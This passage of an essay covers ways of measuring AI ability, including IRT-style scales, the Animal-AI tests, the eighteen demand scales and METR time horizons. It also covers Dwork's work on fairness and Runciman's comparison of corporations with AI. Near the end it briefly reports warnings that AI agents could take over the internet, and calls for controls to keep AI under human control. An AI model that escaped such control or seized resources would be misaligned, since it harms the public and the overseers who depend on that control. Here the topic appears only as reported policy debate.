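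Psychologists who design tests have a simple formula for this:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A system with an ability of 3 has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 3, a 73 per cent chance at difficulty 2 and a 12 per cent chance at difficulty 5. It should score about 43 per cent on a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at difficulties 2 and 5. If nine tenths of the tasks are at difficulty 2 and the rest at difficulty 5, it should score about 67 per cent, even though its ability hasn't changed.

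Considering the difficulty of tasks also helps distinguish generality from capability. A general system can do many kinds of task, though perhaps only the easy versions, whereas AlphaZero could do very few things at a very high level. Hernández-Orallo told Steffen that the language models of the time were the first really general systems but were not very capable at any one thing.

Hernández-Orallo also applies the distinction to his own work. On his homepage, he complains that BIG-bench, a huge collection of tests for language models that he co-authored with many others, measures only performance despite the word "capabilities" in its title.

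The formula doesn't supply the difficulty of a task or the list of abilities, though. For people, psychologists usually estimate difficulty from the results of thousands of test-takers. This works because people, unlike AI systems, don't change much from one year to the next.

### Tests borrowed from animals

Crosby and Hernández-Orallo got their first list of abilities from the study of animals. They helped organise the Animal-AI Olympics in 2019, a competition in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and food. An agent saw the arena through a small image and could move forwards or backwards and turn. The organisers revealed which objects might appear but kept the 900 tests secret, so entrants had to train for abilities without knowing the tasks. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues described the design in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020).

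Many of the tests came from experiments on real animals. In a test of object permanence, food rolls behind a wall and the agent must look for it. In a detour test, the agent can see the food but must move away from it to get around a barrier. The tests fell into ten categories, from simply fetching food to causal reasoning. Related tests used different layouts, which made it harder to pass by learning a single trick.

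In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues then gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 of the competition's AI agents. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation. The children were clearly better at detours, at object permanence and at finding food by ruling out places it could not be. Both groups did badly at using tools. The gaps were mostly in the intuitive physics that Lake and his colleagues had put on their list, which a single average score would not have shown.

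Those agents were reinforcement learning programs from 2019, so the result is now interesting mainly for its method. In 2024 Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models that could process images in the same arena. Without special training, the models could do some of the tests, but the children still did better.

### Eighteen scales for language models

Animal-AI requires a real or simulated body. Hernández-Orallo and many colleagues later designed a method for text, presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Nature published a revised version under the same title (Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

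They rate the questions first, giving each one a level from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, according to how much it demands. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which also make it harder. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

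Each level has a written description and three examples, so a language model can do the rating. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model and each scale, they plotted how success fell as demand rose and fitted a curve like that in the formula above. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Because the levels come from written descriptions, a model's measured ability doesn't change when a better model comes out.

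The scales can help explain why a model gets very different scores on benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5, 61.8, 59.1 and 13.3 per cent on four such benchmarks. Someone could cite the first score to argue that the model can reason, or the last to argue that it can't. On the scales, its abilities in the relevant kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. The first benchmark mostly requires reasoning at level 2 or below, and the last mostly requires levels 4 and 5. The third requires less reasoning than the second but a lot of scientific knowledge, which explains why the model did slightly worse on it.

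According to the ratings, none of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of the abilities its designers claimed to test and avoided making heavy demands on other abilities. For example, a test of medical calculation depended mainly on whether a model could find the right details in a long text.

For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to estimate, from a question's ratings, how likely the model was to answer it correctly. They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and checked how often the program had given a better chance to the question the model got right. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The programs were right about 84 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81 per cent on tasks they had not seen before and 75 per cent on entirely new benchmarks. A much larger language model, trained to make the same predictions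 from the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar questions but lost more accuracy on new ones.

The scales predict well, but their accuracy falls as the questions become less familiar, which is where ability-oriented evaluation is supposed to help most. They also cover few kinds of intelligence so far. Version 1 is for text only and doesn't fully cover navigation, so it couldn't properly assess Jacobs's squirrels. It also has very few good questions at level 5 and above, although AI systems have improved a great deal since the researchers chose their 15 models.

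One surprise for the debate about human-like AI was that models trained to reason at length before answering, even some small ones, were better at modelling other minds. This suggests that some of what Lake and his colleagues called intuitive psychology can come from general training in reasoning, at least when it is tested with written questions. However, most of the benchmarks hardly tested intuitive psychology.

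### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a simpler scale that measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task, and find the length at which the chance is 50 per cent. This length is the model's time horizon. In the terms of the formula, the time horizon is an ability, with human time as the difficulty.

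Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The longest estimate then rose from about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. It would now be difficult to describe the leading models as general but not very capable.

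The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". This was partly because METR was running out of difficult tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that there were few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long a person would need for them.

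Another reason is that many valuable tasks have no answer to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, but they were still improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning is easier to apply.

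The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

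METR also treats length differently from Zhou and colleagues, who designed the 18 scales. They count the time a task takes among the factors that make it harder without requiring more of any particular ability. Ten easy sums take longer than one and give a system more chances to make a mistake, but the arithmetic is no harder. METR bases its measure on length, which makes sense for a program that has to work alone for a day, since keeping a long project on course is an ability too. But a time horizon can't show whether a model failed because it lost track, lacked some knowledge or couldn't do the reasoning.

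It may not carry over to ordinary work either. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had reported for AI on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used estimates derived from another index rather than METR's own measurements of the same models, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even a much smaller gap would mean that a model's horizon on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to how long it can work unsupervised on an ordinary job.

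## What kinds of AI does society need?

The evening session addressed the organisers' third aim, choosing which kinds of intelligence to work on for the benefit of society. The organisers also wanted to discuss how to measure progress on those priorities, and what democracies could learn from their long experience with corporations and states. Corporations and states are artificial agents in the sense that people made them and they make their own decisions. Cynthia Dwork spoke first, followed by David Runciman.

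### Why equal treatment of groups isn't enough

Dwork's slides for "Fair questions" deal with programs that sort people, such as those that decide who gets a loan or sees an advertisement. They start with forms of discrimination that are hard to detect. A lender that leaves race out of its program can still use postcodes that indicate race. A company can also advertise to the right number of people from a minority but choose those who can't afford to buy. This would satisfy statistical parity, the rule that a group's share of the people selected should match its share of the population.

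Other rules compare how often a program makes mistakes in each group. The slides include an equation that links the error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

For a program that flags people likely to default on a loan, p is the share of a group who would default. FPR is the share of non-defaulters it flags, PPV is the share of its flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of defaulters it misses.

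Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. In both groups, the program catches 80 per cent of defaulters, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct. Among 100 people in group A, it flags 40 defaulters and 10 of the 50 people who would have repaid. Among 100 in group B, it flags 16 defaulters and 4 of the 80 who would have repaid. Someone who would have repaid therefore has a 20 per cent chance of being wrongly refused in group A and a 5 per cent chance in group B. No imperfect program can make all three rates equal across the groups unless both default equally often.

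### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork's alternative is individual fairness, which compares people two at a time. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, stated it as a rule:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of chances that the program gives person x, and D is the difference between two people's chances. The measure d is how much the two people differ for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1 on d and one has a 70 per cent chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 per cent.

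The program assigns probabilities because a strict cut-off would break the rule. If a credit score of 700 guarantees a loan and 699 guarantees a refusal, two nearly identical people get opposite answers. Within the rule's limits, the lender can still choose the probabilities that best suit its business, and a computer can find them efficiently.

The "awareness" in the title refers to knowing who is similar to whom, which may require knowing who belongs to which group. One slide gives a shorthand example in which a member of one group who studied mathematics may be equivalent to a non-member who studied finance. A recruitment program that ignores group membership would not account for this similarity.

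The rule only limits differences in treatment, so a lender that refuses everyone satisfies it. *What's fair about individual fairness*, a conference presentation, similarly objects that a program can treat similar people alike and still make people systematically worse off for no good reason. Individual fairness is therefore at best one requirement among several.

The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to supply the measure, d. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available was among the most challenging parts of their framework. On her slides for the symposium, Dwork labelled it "Science Fiction". She conjectured that it was necessary, and asked how AI could help to learn it.

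Christina Ilvento, who worked with Dwork at Harvard, tried to learn the measure from people's judgments. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), she wrote that the need for such a measure had prevented anyone from using individual fairness in practice. She proposed approximating one by asking a human judge a limited number of questions about a sample of people, then extending the answers to others.

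Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020), in *Abstracting Fairness*, asked less of the judge, who only has to accept or reject whole programs. Each program the judge accepts divides people into those who get a yes and those who get a no. This gives a crude measure in which two people are 0 apart if they get the same answer and 1 apart if they don't. The basic method uses brute force, and even 20 applicants allow more than a million different sets of decisions. The result is mostly of theoretical interest, but it shows that someone who can reliably recognise an unfair program has enough information to provide a rough measure of similarity.

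Both methods assume a judge who knows what is fair, so the problem becomes how to choose that judge. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) points out that people still have to define similarity for each context, because a young, obese person and an old, fit one may have a similar risk of stroke.

Dwork has also worked on another approach, called outcome indistinguishability. It starts from a puzzle, included in the Simons Foundation's announcement of one of her lectures, about the probability of an event that can happen only once. A tumour either spreads or it doesn't, so nobody can check whether a patient's chance was 30 per cent. A program passes Dwork's test if an auditor can't tell real outcomes from outcomes generated according to its predictions. George explained in *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern* that an auditor who can see the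 predictions can run a stricter test than one who sees only the outcomes, and that one who can try the program on chosen people can run a stricter test still. This approach makes predictions easier to check, but it doesn't supply d, and a program could pass by accurately predicting the results of an unfair society.

### What a fair program can't see

Two fair programs can be unfair in combination. Dwork's slides give the example of a job advertiser and an appliance advertiser competing for one space on a web page. Suppose the job advertiser's program has a 50 per cent chance of bidding to reach a certain man and the same chance of bidding to reach an equally qualified woman. The appliance advertiser's program has an 80 per cent chance of bidding for the woman and a 20 per cent chance of bidding for the man, which the rule allows if the two are 0.6 apart as likely buyers. If the programs bid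 independently and the appliance advertiser always bids more, the man has a 40 per cent chance of seeing the job advertisement and the woman has a 10 per cent chance. Dwork and Ilvento had proved that such unfairness can arise with any two tasks that have different, nontrivial measures of similarity.

Dwork asked how AI could develop the "situational awareness" to avoid this. Her slides then describe a future in which AI represents people in online negotiations. She expected this to be a source of great inequity, much as access to good lawyers is now. She wondered whether such agents should give each other some slack, and described the subject as completely open, without even basic definitions.

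Dwork's last example came from American law. In 1974 the Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart wrote that federal courts could not try to change racial segregation unless government had helped to cause it. Dwork contrasted this with Richard Rothstein's work on "the myth of de facto segregation", the idea that neighbourhoods became segregated without government involvement. A program trained on complete data about who lives where today could not determine which account is right. In the later lecture that George reported, Dwork said that people whose data could produce only a sexist scoring function should get different data instead of producing one.

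The slides describe abilities that a benchmark score would rarely show, though they don't list priorities for AI. A fair system would have to take account of the other systems around it and recognise when its data can't answer the question.

### Corporations as thinking machines

Runciman's interests included how corporations and markets differ from robots, according to the biography in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (Runciman, 2017). He wrote in his London Review of Books diary that he spoke about corporations at the symposium, so his talk probably made a similar argument to the diary.

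It begins with the claim that corporations are artificial thinking machines. They take in information and produce decisions that cannot be reduced to any individual's input. For example, suppose a board of three directors will launch a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable. One director thinks it is unsafe, another thinks it is illegal, and the third thinks it will lose money, but each is satisfied on the other two points. If they vote on each point separately, every point passes by two votes to one, and the company launches the product even though all three directors think it should not.

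The philosopher Christian List uses formal results about cases like this to argue that an organised group can be an agent distinct from its members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals, or states that work like them, and can act on them. Economists already explain firms this way. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, running on social "hardware" instead of electronics. A contributor to Edge similarly called corporations and nation states early intelligences whose goals can drift from those of their founders.

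Runciman then argued that corporations are hard to hold to account. He quoted the 18th-century jurist Edward Thurlow, who said they have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". When a company misbehaves, people look for a human to blame, but Travis Kalanick could leave Uber and the business would carry on. Runciman thought three centuries of law had defined corporate responsibility in great detail without revealing much about how corporations think.

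List cites the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts did not hold any individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks the company itself should have answered for it, for example through its assets or its licence to operate. He expects similar gaps in responsibility when an AI system causes harm even though everyone involved was careful. He therefore argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of moral agency or somebody has agreed to take on the liability.

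List acknowledges that wanting to avoid a gap in responsibility doesn't prove that a company or a machine is fit to bear it. Hurricanes cause harm, for example, but nobody blames them. He cites Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who deny that either robots or groups can be morally responsible. Their objection leaves much of Runciman's comparison intact and makes his worry more serious, because there may be nobody to hold fully to account in either case.

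Runciman concluded that corporations were, for now, the biggest threat to human survival. If people ended up making killer robots, he wrote, it would be because the corporations they worked for "didn't know how to stop it".

### Where the likeness fails

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) extended the argument to states. He writes that modern states and corporations transformed human life over the past few centuries, making people richer and longer-lived but also bringing world wars and environmental damage. He calls this the First Singularity, borrowing the futurists' name for a coming transformation by AI. States and corporations spread because people could copy the same basic design from one country to another. They also supplied the power that made AI possible. He thinks what matters most now is how states and corporations compete or cooperate with AI, since these artificial agents may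 have more in common with each other than with us.

He concedes that it seems counter-intuitive to call something made of people a machine. List describes this difference more precisely. People are the parts of a group agent, which can't act unless some of them do. People design an AI system and switch it on, but after that it may need little or nothing from them. A company's employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, but an AI system has no parts that can do these things.

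AI systems can also make decisions much faster than companies. A company usually decides only as fast as people can read, meet and argue, which gives courts and journalists some chance to catch up. A program such as AlphaZero can make millions of decisions in a few hours. Experience with corporations is therefore a better guide to who should answer for an AI system's decisions than to how quickly those decisions could get out of control. It may make AI systems look easier to control than they are, and people haven't entirely solved the problem of controlling even corporations.

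### Companies that ask for limits

The events of 2026 were something like a test of Runciman's remark about killer robots. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for a slowdown. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months. The next day, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it took nine hours for the four biggest AI companies to endorse a slower pace.

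They repeated the call on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei wanted independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop the next. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

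This looks like strong support for Runciman, since the people in charge of the companies were asking somebody else to stop them. But Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, so a company can evidently pause if its leaders want it to. It can't make its competitors pause, and Amodei wrote that only a legal requirement could "ensure universal compliance". Runciman blamed a decision-making process inside the corporation that nobody understands. Amodei's explanation depends more on competition between corporations, which would be a problem even if each of them were perfectly transparent.

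David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was less flattering and called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying with such rules and small ones can't. His explanation would fit Runciman's view of corporations as money-making machines, and it could be true even if Amodei is sincere. The six-week delay is slight evidence against it, since a delay hurts the company that makes it. The industry was also divided. In September the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, gave the advice to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

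The companies had in effect asked the state, one of Runciman's older artificial agents, to restrain the others. VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, the result was a voluntary accord at the White House and no new laws.

### The last panel

Dwork and Runciman then joined Zoubin Ghahramani for a 40-minute discussion titled *Should we prioritize research on human-like AI or something different?* (Dwork, Runciman and Ghahramani, 2017). The organisers also planned to ask the panel whether AI should be more rational or more emotional, self-centred or social, and what to make of organisations that combine people with AI systems. Ghahramani had a personal stake in the last subject because he had recently become chief scientist at Uber, the company Runciman used as an example in his diary when he asked whether a corporation can be intelligent. Nobody appears to have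 published an account of the panel's answers.
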